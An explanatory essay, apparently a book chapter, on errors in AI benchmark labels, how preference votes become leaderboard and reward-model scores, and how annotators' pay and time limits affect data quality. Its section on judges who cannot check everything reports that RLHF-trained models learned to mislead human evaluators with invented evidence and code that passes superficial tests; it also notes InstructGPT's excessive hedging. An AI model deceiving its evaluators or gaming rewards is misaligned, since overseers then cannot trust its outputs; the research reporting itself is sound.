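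The finding for the full ImageNet test is fairly reassuring. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 only if the share of mislabelled photographs rose from about 3% to 9%. Rankings on other tests may be less stable. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of tests in which models turn questions into database queries. According to the audit, correcting the questions and reference answers could change the ranking of methods.

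### "Platinum" tests

When models score around 95% on a test, developers tend to blame the remaining errors on bad labels and move on to a harder test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked whether this was fair. They gave questions from fifteen older tests to several leading models. If any model got a question wrong, a person inspected it, then corrected the answer or removed the question. The researchers called the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks.

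Most of the faults were in the questions. In the fourteen text-only tests, Vendrow and colleagues removed 310 of 3,062 questions as badly written and corrected the answers to only 26. One of the 26 stated that there were 14 bags of cookies, asked how many bags there were, and listed the answer as 2. In the fifteenth test, which is about pictures, they removed 352 of 600 questions, including one that asked whether a baby was wearing socks when it was impossible to tell from the picture.

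Some bad questions came directly from how the test makers had set up the work. The reading test SQuAD2.0 includes questions that the accompanying passage cannot answer, to test whether a model declines to answer them. One of them is "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" Vendrow and colleagues traced it to a worker who had changed "is" to "isn't" in an older question. The worker had written a question that the passage couldn't answer, as required, but it was of little use for testing a model.

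In four of the tests, bad items outnumbered the mistakes that leading models were reported to make. On most of the cleaned tests, no model as of January 2025 got a perfect score, so label errors had obscured some real failures. The cleaning began with items where a model disagreed with the reference answer, so it missed any bad item on which every model matched that answer.

### Humanity's Last Exam

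Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the questions, and the best 550 earned prizes of $500 or $5,000. The organisers accepted a question only if leading models failed it. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review.

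This filter makes the test hard, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong reference answer, and models solve 80% of the 950 sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all 50 flawed ones, because a model that solves one correctly appears to fail. The flawed share rises from 5% to 21% before any human reviews the questions. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports the same effect in image tests made up of pictures that models got wrong.

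According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), reviewers then had to catch the errors, but the organisers did not expect them to check a solution fully if doing so would take more than five minutes. After release, the organisers offered rewards for error reports and recruited students to solve a sample of questions in full.

Estimates of the remaining errors vary. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research organisation FutureHouse checked these answers against published literature and found about 29% incorrect or misleading. Experts working for the exam's organisers disputed 15.4% of answers across all subjects, and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found 16 wrong or physically impossible reference answers among 99 physics questions.

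Part of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from how the checkers counted. The organisers used several reviewers and let the question's author reply. If one dissenting expert had been enough to count an answer as disputed, their figure would have been 25%. They argue, plausibly, that a lone reviewer may not know of a decades-old paper that settles the matter. But an author with a prize and a co-authorship at stake has a reason to defend a bad answer.

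Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, tried to repair the whole test. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which does not affect a model's score, so the three quarters of questions that were revised or left uncertain did not all have wrong answers. The table gives scores on the text-only questions before and after the repair. The last two columns cover only the subset whose question or answer changed.

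| Model | All, before | All, after | Changed, before | Changed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

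The order on the full test stayed the same, apart from a broken tie. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2 went from third to first.

The errors lowered some models' scores more than others. Gemini's old score was 84% of its new one, while DeepSeek's was only 68%. If the errors had been unrelated to the models' own mistakes, these percentages would have been about the same. Some models may have matched more of the faulty answers, perhaps because the questions were public and had got into their training data, but this cannot be confirmed from the scores alone.

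The repaired answers may themselves be biased. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, though Qwen gained slightly less than the average model. They also used models' answers to help find errors and suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but a reviewer who sees several models give the same answer may be inclined to accept it.

### Wrong labels and real disagreement

An audit's error rate depends heavily on what it counts as an error. Larson and Leach separate four cases in the RVL-CDIP pages. A different category is right for 3.84%, and this is the only problem that correcting the label solves. No category fits 5.17%. Another 1.49% fit two or more categories, including the one assigned, and 0.98% remained unclear after review.

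Whether a label is wrong can depend on a rule that somebody had to invent. RVL-CDIP's creators never published definitions of its categories, and scanned cheques appeared under both "budget" and "invoice". Larson and Leach assigned cheques to "budget" because they were more common there. Under that rule, a cheque labelled "invoice" is an error, although the opposite rule would have been just as sensible.

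Competent people may disagree on questions of judgement without anyone making a mistake. Chochlakis and colleagues propose treating a label as reasonable if someone who would have chosen differently can still accept the reasoning behind it. By this standard, calling a sarcastic post "angry" may be reasonable even if most people would call it "joyful", but calling a recipe "angry" probably isn't.

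A majority label hides disagreement among workers. Suppose that on a fifth of the posts in a hate speech test, three in five competent people say "hateful" and two say "not hateful", while everyone agrees on the rest. If the test uses the majority view as its reference label, a competent person scores 92% on average without making any mistakes. A model that scores 97% is better than that person at predicting the majority view, but it isn't necessarily a better judge of hate speech.

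Using experts as labellers does not always ensure accurate labels. Díaz and colleagues describe a study in which people marked whether a passage stated a link between two medical terms. Medical experts were more likely than others to mark a link that the text did not state, because they already knew it was true.

Test makers can drop disputed questions, accept more than one answer, or score a model against the full spread of people's answers. Dropping disputed questions gives a cleaner score, but it then covers only clear-cut cases. In the repair of Humanity's Last Exam, dropping them would have affected some subjects much more than others. Among the questions that failed the initial check, reviewers could usually decide whether a maths or biology answer was right, but they left about two thirds to three quarters of engineering and humanities answers as uncertain.

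### The people who check the labels

Correcting a test set takes more data work. For the audit of ten test sets, Mechanical Turk workers made about 78,000 judgements, five for each of 15,620 candidate label errors. Northcutt and colleagues thank a contributor to the expert review by name, but the workers are anonymous.

Seven undergraduate volunteers checked RVL-CDIP over about two years. At ten seconds a page, a single pass through 400,000 pages takes more than 1,100 hours. Larson and Leach could not rely on confident learning to find the errors, because a model trained on so many systematic errors assigns high probability to the wrong labels. Their earlier check of 16,000 pages had also slightly underestimated the error rate, perhaps because some patterns are visible only to someone who reads a whole category.

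People who write hard questions can get more recognition than those who check them. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam are named as co-authors, as are students who audited it while at Scale AI. Zhai and colleagues list more than 30 authors from Alibaba but call the outside expert teams who screened and repaired the questions "suppliers". A reader who wants to know why a disputed chemistry answer changed can more easily find the person who wrote it than the person who corrected it.

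Software can reduce the number of items people need to check. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, 81% of flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. But unflagged items usually far outnumber flagged ones, so many faults can remain. If the method flagged 500 items in a test of 10,000, people who checked only those would find about 405 faults and miss about 285. AI models used as checkers also miss faults. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, they missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found, and in one of the image sets they missed almost all of them.

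## How workers' preferences become quality scores

Many requests to a chatbot have no single right answer. Hundreds of emails would politely turn down a wedding invitation, so a developer can't grade a model's attempt against a single reference answer. Instead, a person reads two attempts and picks the better one. The developer can use these preference comparisons to train a reward model or rank chatbots on a leaderboard, and essentially the same formula turns choices into scores in both cases.

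### From wins to points

The formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It gives every competitor one score and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores. Leaderboards usually put the scores on the 400-point scale known from chess ratings, on which

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400))

where the lead is A's score minus B's. Working backwards from a win rate,

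lead = 400 × log₁₀(win rate ÷ (1 − win rate))

| Win rate | Lead in points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 51.4% | 10 |
| 56% | 42 |
| 60% | 70 |
| 71% | 156 |
| 85% | 301 |

A small shift in people's judgements noticeably changes a score. If four raters in a hundred switch from A to B, A's win rate drops from 60% to 56% and its lead from 70 points to 42. Small leads also take many votes to establish. If two models are about equally good, reducing the margin of error to 10 points takes about 4,600 votes comparing them.

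The scoring model also predicts results for pairs that voters have never compared. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A leads C by 141 points and should beat it 69% of the time. These predictions can be wrong when people want different things from different models. If voters mostly tested A against B on computer code and B against C on poems, a single score per model would describe neither skill well.

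A model's score also depends on how ties are counted. Chatbot Arena, the best-known public leaderboard, in effect counts a tie as half a win for each side, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. A model with 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties therefore has a win rate of 60% and a lead of 70 points. If the operator dropped the ties, the win rate would be 62.5% and the lead 89 points.

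Only differences between scores mean anything, so the operator has to fix one score by hand. Chatbot Arena set an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114. On that scale, a model with a score of 1,200 has an expected win rate of 62% against Mixtral.

### Training a reward model

A leaderboard has one score per chatbot, while a reward model calculates a score for each reply from the text itself. It can therefore grade replies that nobody has read. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI trained it in three steps:

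1. Labellers wrote sample answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine replies from best to worst. OpenAI trained a reward model on every pair of replies in each ranking.
3. The chatbot answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and OpenAI adjusted the chatbot to earn higher scores. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the version trained in step 1.

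For each pair in step 2, training reduces a quantity called the loss:

loss = −ln(1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of preferred reply − score of other reply)))

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred reply 1.0 and the other 0.6. The Bradley-Terry formula (with *e* in place of 10 and no 400) then gives a 60% chance that the labeller would choose as she did, and the loss is 0.51. If the scores were reversed, the chance would be 40% and the loss 0.91. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss.

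The number of comparisons in such a dataset can greatly exaggerate the amount of human judgement in it. A ranking of nine replies produces 36 pairs, but they all reflect one person's taste on one prompt. OpenAI's 33,000 rankings produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, less any ties. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, meaning it fitted the training rankings too closely and did worse on new ones. Training on all the pairs from a prompt at once solved the problem.

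Nobody labelled the answers in step 3, so any habit that labellers had rewarded could spread well beyond the replies they saw. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged so much partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts.

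### InstructGPT's labellers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked replies and wrote answers to sensitive prompts. OpenAI's researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The researchers also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

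Labellers were thus hired partly for agreeing with the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their own preferences shaped the model, since they also wrote the instructions and answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room. Those instructions changed from prioritising helpfulness in the training data to prioritising truthfulness and harmlessness in the final tests, so a labeller who followed them could prefer one reply in training and the other in testing.

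Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, about as often as researchers on an earlier project about summaries, who agreed 73% of the time. Disagreement limits how well a reward model can predict an individual's choices. If labellers always chose one of two replies, a model that always picked the more popular reply would match an individual labeller between 73% and 84% of the time. The match would be 73% if labellers split evenly on some comparisons and agreed completely on the rest, and 84% if they disagreed equally often on every comparison.

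OpenAI divided its labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the fifth group. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so the training data did not show whether nearly everyone would prefer a reply or only half would.

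OpenAI also hired a separate set of labellers who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team. This is good evidence that the model had not merely learned the quirks of 40 people, but weaker evidence of what the public would prefer, because the new labellers came from the same vendors. Nineteen of the original labellers answered a survey. Roughly three quarters of them were under 35, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups. Seventeen agreed that the pay was fair and none disagreed, though OpenAI, their client, ran the survey and about half the team did not reply.

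The original labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, a lead of about 300 Elo points. When OpenAI gave GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples, the figure dropped to 71%, or 156 points. InstructGPT had not changed, so anyone reporting a win rate should describe the comparison model as well as the raters.

Researchers do not always know this much about newer models. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that three open-weight models (models that anyone can download), two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma, tended to side with crowd workers over experts when judging other models' answers. One possible reason is that crowd workers supplied the preferences used to train the three models, but Jha could not test this without knowing where any of their preference data came from.

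### Votes from unpaid volunteers

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. The founders' paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), lists sponsors that include the venture capital firm a16z and several companies whose models the site ranks, such as Google and Microsoft. The project became a company in April 2025, first called LMArena and now Arena.

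LMArena does not pay its voters, but it earns money from their votes. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a service that sells developers analytics it describes as "based on community feedback". By June 2026 the service's annualized revenue was $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026). Customers pay for what they use, so this revenue could fall quickly. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

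Voting counts as data work even though it is unpaid, but not as invisible labour, because voters don't do it to get or keep a paid job. One argument for calling it labour in the ordinary sense is that other people earn wages for the same task. For example, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) ranked 28 models using the preferences of 23,404 people on Prolific, who received £9 an hour. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, has said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which all pay their raters.

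In return, Arena's voters get free use of models that might otherwise cost money. They ask their own questions, have no targets or deadlines, and can leave without voting. Nobody can reject their work, and they don't depend on it for income. LMArena argues that the lack of payment improves the votes, because people who vote out of interest have no reason to pretend. This is plausible, although someone who mainly wants free answers has little reason to read both replies carefully.

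By a rough estimate, paying voters would not be prohibitively expensive. LMArena reported more than 2 million votes a month when it launched its paid service. If each vote takes a minute, paying £9 an hour would cost about £300,000 a month, or £3.6 million a year. This excludes the time voters spend writing prompts, which developers also value. Voting unpaid in exchange for access to the models seems reasonable for people who would have used them anyway. The exchange seems less generous to the specialists LMArena says "you can't hire through labeling firms", since Mercor charges AI companies $60 to $200 an hour for experts' judgements, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*.

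### The dispute over private testing

The most detailed criticism of the leaderboard is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025). Several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models. They found that a few large developers had tested many unnamed variants on the site before choosing one to release. Meta tested 27 in the month before it launched Llama 4.

A developer who tests many variants and releases the top scorer will tend to pick one that scored high partly by luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a developer can still benefit from such noise. If 27 identical copies each had a margin of about 21 points, as these two did, the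 highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

How much this matters depends on how many votes each variant gets. Arena put the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would fade as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues reported much larger boosts, but from a simulation, which is weaker evidence than the real entries. Their paper is also inconsistent, with one passage giving about 100 points for 10 variants and another about 50 for 20. Arena objected that the size of the boost depended on how much the simulated scores varied, which Singh and colleagues had chosen.

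Even after new votes remove the effect of luck, developers still gain an advantage by choosing among variants that really differ. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena considers this a benefit, because voters help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers are finding the model that does best on Arena, which may not be the best for other purposes.

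They tested this by training models on different mixtures of data. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an LLM judge, so the result doesn't measure how much a model would gain with human voters. The result still suggests that a developer with more of the volunteers' data can improve a model's performance on questions like those the volunteers ask, without improving it much elsewhere.

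Large developers got more of that data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. Arena complained that the paper put open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the open-weight ones brings the paper's total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena denied giving anyone special treatment. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter variants if there was capacity. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. This should remove most of the effect of luck on the score, but it would not reveal how the other variants scored. The programmer Simon Willison made a similar complaint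 about Arena's first response, arguing that unpublished scores encourage developers to game the system and hide how often they fail. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit the number of variants, for instance to three at a time.

### How few votes can change first place

Even without private testing, which model tops the leaderboard can depend on very few people. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would put a different model first. Trying every set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two closely ranked models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the scores. Removing 0.003% of the votes, which would be one or two in a set of 50,000, was enough to change the leader on Chatbot Arena.

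This is a worst case, because Huang and colleagues chose the votes that mattered most. Removing the same number at random would usually leave the ranking unchanged. Their result mainly shows that the top models were almost tied, so there was little reason to think the first-place model was better. A developer who advertises first place is still giving great weight to a couple of strangers' votes.

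Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert raters and carefully written prompts, were more stable. Rankings based on LLM judges' verdicts were about as fragile as those based on people's votes.

Deliberate manipulation is also possible, though it takes more votes. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred added votes changed the top ranks, and other work showing that an attacker can recognise a model from its answers even when its name is hidden. That attacker can then vote for the same model every time.

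### What a preference can miss

A preference comparison records which reply is better, but both may be poor. Arena's "both are bad" button lets voters report this, though a Bradley-Terry ranking can only treat the vote as a tie or leave it out. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used the button to study whether voters' standards had changed. They analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had stayed the same.

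For a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The rise was similar among the same voters over time, so it did not come only from harsher newcomers; existing voters had also become harder to please. During 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes did not change.

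Leaderboard scores can therefore rise without voters becoming more satisfied. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to beat one from May 2023 about 78% of the time, a lead of 220 points. Yet voters rejected both replies in 20.6% of all comparisons at the end of the period, up from 19.4% at the start. Chen and colleagues could not read the prompts and adjusted for difficulty using labels assigned by a language model, so a gradual move to harder questions may explain some of the rise. If voters' standards did rise, developers who train on ratings of whether an answer is acceptable should adjust for the date before combining ratings from 2023 and 2024.

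People can also prefer a reply that is wrong. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that overall preference scores reflect many kinds of error but give too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. The researchers varied how assertive the answers were, and people preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also affected which errors people marked, so asking raters to mark errors did not fully solve the problem. The study also found preliminary evidence that training on such preferences makes a model more assertive. The models in that experiment are now old, and raters may since have learned to distrust a confident tone.

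Leaderboard operators can correct for some features of style. LMArena describes work on separating the effects of tone and formatting from the rest of a preference. One way is to add a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula. If model A leads by 70 points, and the operator estimates from all the votes that 30 of those points come from its longer answers, its corrected lead is 40. The operator must still decide whether to count length as style, since a longer answer may be more useful.

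A similar correction for factual errors would work only if somebody first found them. InstructGPT's labellers could find such errors when the prompt included the source text, as when a user asked for a summary. They marked invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers to these prompts, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. But an Arena voter who asks about a drug's side effects may not know the answer. They can tell which reply is clearer, but unless they look up the facts, they may vote for the one that gets the side effects wrong.

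## Whether pay and time limits change the answers

Critics of data work often say that poor conditions produce poor data. They argue that workers with low piece rates or short time allowances work faster and make more mistakes, and that these mistakes get into the reference labels or preference comparisons and make the AI systems' scores based on them inaccurate. Researchers have tested most of these steps, but separately, and mostly on tasks like proofreading and sorting photographs. I know of no study that traces the effect of a change in pay through to a chatbot's score.

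Most of the evidence that low pay makes people hurry comes from what workers say about themselves and each other. In *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers*, one worker writes, "If the hit is underpaid, they will probably rush through" (a "hit" is a task on Mechanical Turk). But high pay can have the same effect. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed 148 US workers for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, and one explained that people rush through very well-paid tasks to do as many as possible before others take them.

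### Experiments on pay

In two experiments on Mechanical Turk, Mason and Watts (2009) found that people did more tasks when they were paid more, but did not do them any better. They attributed this to anchoring, in which workers on higher pay also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money did not motivate them to take more care.

Later results conflict. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022) lists studies in which quality rose with pay, rose and then fell, or stayed the same. *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* found that pay affected workers' satisfaction and whether they dropped out, but not their performance. Robertson and Yoon, in *You Get What You Pay For*, found that pay had substantial effects on effort and attention. In *The Multi-Dimensional Effects of Reciprocity on Worker Effort* (2012), people were paid a high or low wage to enter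 survey data for a charity. The better-paid group entered about the same number of surveys but made fewer errors, the reverse of what Mason and Watts found.

Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig (2015) studied workers in the United States and India in *The Relationship Between Motivation, Monetary Compensation, and Data Quality*. According to the review *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research*, they found that pay generally did not affect internal consistency (how well a person's answers to related questions fit together). Internal consistency is a weak test for labelling, because a worker can be consistently wrong.

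*The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives* also compared the two countries, reanalysing an experiment that measured effort by having Mechanical Turk workers press two keys in turn for ten minutes. It concludes that money's advantage over psychological encouragement, such as telling people how well others do, is greater in rich Western cultures. But pressing keys requires no judgement, so the result is weak evidence about whether better pay would improve labels in either country.

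Pay also affects who does the work. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* describes a learning task that paid 25 cents and attracted one participant in 12 hours. Researchers therefore can't compare two pay rates just by posting the task at both, because most workers would choose the better-paid version.

### When a bonus helps

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, avoided this problem by assigning 1,000 workers to different pay schemes after they had accepted the task. The workers received a base payment of 50 cents to look for 20 spelling mistakes that the researchers had put into an article. One group was promised another dollar regardless of performance. A second was promised it only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, and a third was told nothing about a bonus.

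Both groups with a bonus found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than the group without one. The conditional bonus was cheaper, at a total of 97 cents per worker instead of $1.50. Both gains were only just statistically significant, but a second experiment with new workers found a similar gain of 1.2 mistakes from the conditional bonus. A bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect. Demanding that workers find every mistake did not clearly help either, perhaps because some gave up.

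Ho and colleagues then tried a conditional one-dollar bonus on other tasks:

| Task | Did workers who took longer do better? | Did the bonus improve the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | Yes | Yes |
| Spotting differences between pictures | Yes | Yes |
| Transcribing handwriting | No | Not clearly |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | No | No |

The first two tasks are called "effort-responsive" because people do them better if they try harder. Workers already transcribed 95.2% of the handwriting correctly without a bonus, so there was little left to improve. They got only 75.4% of the speech right, but concentrating harder may not help someone understand an unfamiliar accent.

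Small bonuses and missing comparison groups explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies. Ho and colleagues point out that one study with disappointing results had offered a 3-cent bonus on top of a 30-cent base payment. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, Yin, Chen and Sun found that the size of a bonus made no difference. But their smallest bonus was four times the base payment, and they had no group without a bonus.

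When raters compare chatbot answers, more effort probably improves their judgments in some cases and not in others. A rater who spends longer can look up a date, but one who knows no medicine may gain little from rereading two diagnoses.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied the pay for this work and measured the effect on quality. The closest is *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025). In its experiment, 90 people on Prolific compared AI answers, and some of the questions were checks with known answers. The checks either looked like ordinary comparisons or contained an instruction, such as to pick the first option. The ordinary-looking checks were better at separating accurate annotators from inaccurate ones. This could help a client decide who should get a bonus, but the experiment did not compare levels of pay.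 The paper's mathematical model predicts that annotators who can pass a check comfortably will reduce their effort until they only just pass.

### Too little time to look

In the US survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the work accurately. The survey did not measure their accuracy, so it cannot show how many errors the estimates caused.

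Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, measured accuracy under limits on viewing time. They had three groups of ten people identify the breeds of dogs in 250 photographs. The groups saw each photograph for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds, but could take as long as they liked to answer. Average accuracy was 88.3% at 0.1 seconds, 97.8% at 1 second and 96.0% at 2.5 seconds, with two similar terriers counted as one breed. A model that recognised every breed would therefore score, on average, about 88% against one worker's labels from the 0.1-second group and 98% against one worker's from the 1-second group. The slight fall at 2.5 seconds may be chance, since the groups were so small.

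When Lim and colleagues kept only photographs on which three workers agreed, more than 99% of the labels were right, even in the fastest group. But only 161 photographs qualified in that group, compared with 212 at one second. (The paper describes the rule as a two-thirds majority, but the counts are too low for that, so all three workers probably had to agree.) The fastest group was especially inaccurate when the dog was small in the picture, at 68.8% compared with 95.0% at one second. A requester who dropped the disputed photographs would therefore get accurate labels but an easier set of test photographs.

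A tenth of a second is far less than any rater's allowance, so this experiment shows only that extreme limits cause errors. Records of how long people choose to take are hard to interpret. Lim and colleagues also looked at an older set of photograph labels, made without a time limit, in which 2,425 of 2,543 workers spent longer on the images they got wrong. Hard images probably take longer, so this doesn't show that hurrying would have helped. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) found that workers who took longer gave better answers on some items and worse ones on others.

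### Judges who cannot check everything

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied a harder kind of judgement in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 people three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage, and ten students ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The judges saw outputs from before and after the models' reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), without knowing which were which.

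For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar answers and one on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they imitated the way students checked code by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests. The training barely improved correctness, but it had a large effect on the judges:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
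|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

Approval can rise without any gain in correctness if people start to accept more wrong answers, and a developer who looked only at approval would think the model had improved. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and judges approve 35 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, so approval is 55%. After training, the model still gets 50 right, but its wrong answers are more persuasive. Judges now approve 32 of them, along with the same 35 right answers. Approval rises to 67%, while the judges' error rate rises from 35% to 47%.

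The trained models misled the judges in several ways. On the questions, they invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for actually being correct, the models were correct more often and their wrong outputs misled the judges far less often.

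The time limit probably contributed to the errors. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 3,700 words, which most people need about 15 minutes to read. The judges had three minutes. But Wen and colleagues had no group of judges without a limit, so we can't tell from their study how much extra time would have helped. Time pressure is not the whole explanation, because the judgements behind the first reward model came from people who had worked without a limit. Low pay did not cause the errors, since judges earned $3 for each correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for each wrong one, which is at least $30 an hour at three minutes per question.

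*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) varied the time limit, though only from 60 to 90 seconds. Judges were more accurate with the longer limit, most clearly when they saw the passage without any arguments about the answer. Together with Wen's high error rates, this makes the US raters' complaint plausible, but nobody has tested the time estimates that raters actually get.

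### Training and instructions

In the AWU-CWA survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. There is some experimental evidence that better preparation helps. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) had the same annotators compare AI answers under three conditions and trained a reward model on each set of judgements. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the reward model's average test score rose by 0.4 points. With guidelines and notes on what a good answer needed, it rose by 1.1 points. It rose most when annotators could also use search engines and other language models, though part of that gain may come from the other models' judgement.

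Telling workers what the labels are for may also help. In the survey by Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 69.1% of workers said knowing a question's purpose would have helped them with confusing tasks. A minimum time per task seems less useful, since 41.5% said they spent the extra minutes on something else.

### Fear of rejection

To test the effect of fear of rejection, Ho and colleagues also guaranteed half of the proofreaders their base payment if they found at least one mistake. Among workers who were not offered a bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. Fear of rejection therefore seems to make people more careful, which may be why *Pay for performance* found good work even at very low pay.

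The same fear can bias answers to questions of judgement. The platform workers Miceli and Posada studied in Venezuela learned to guess what the client wanted. Suppose a worker thinks a post is hateful, but sees a 70% chance that the client will accept only "not hateful". At 10 cents a label, her honest answer earns 3 cents on average, while "not hateful" earns 7. Doubling the pay per label would widen the gap from 4 cents to 8, so higher pay could make the problem worse if the client can still reject her answer.

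Miceli and Posada's interviews are good evidence that workers adapt in this way, but they do not measure how many labels change as a result. Majority voting would not remove the error when workers make the same wrong guess.

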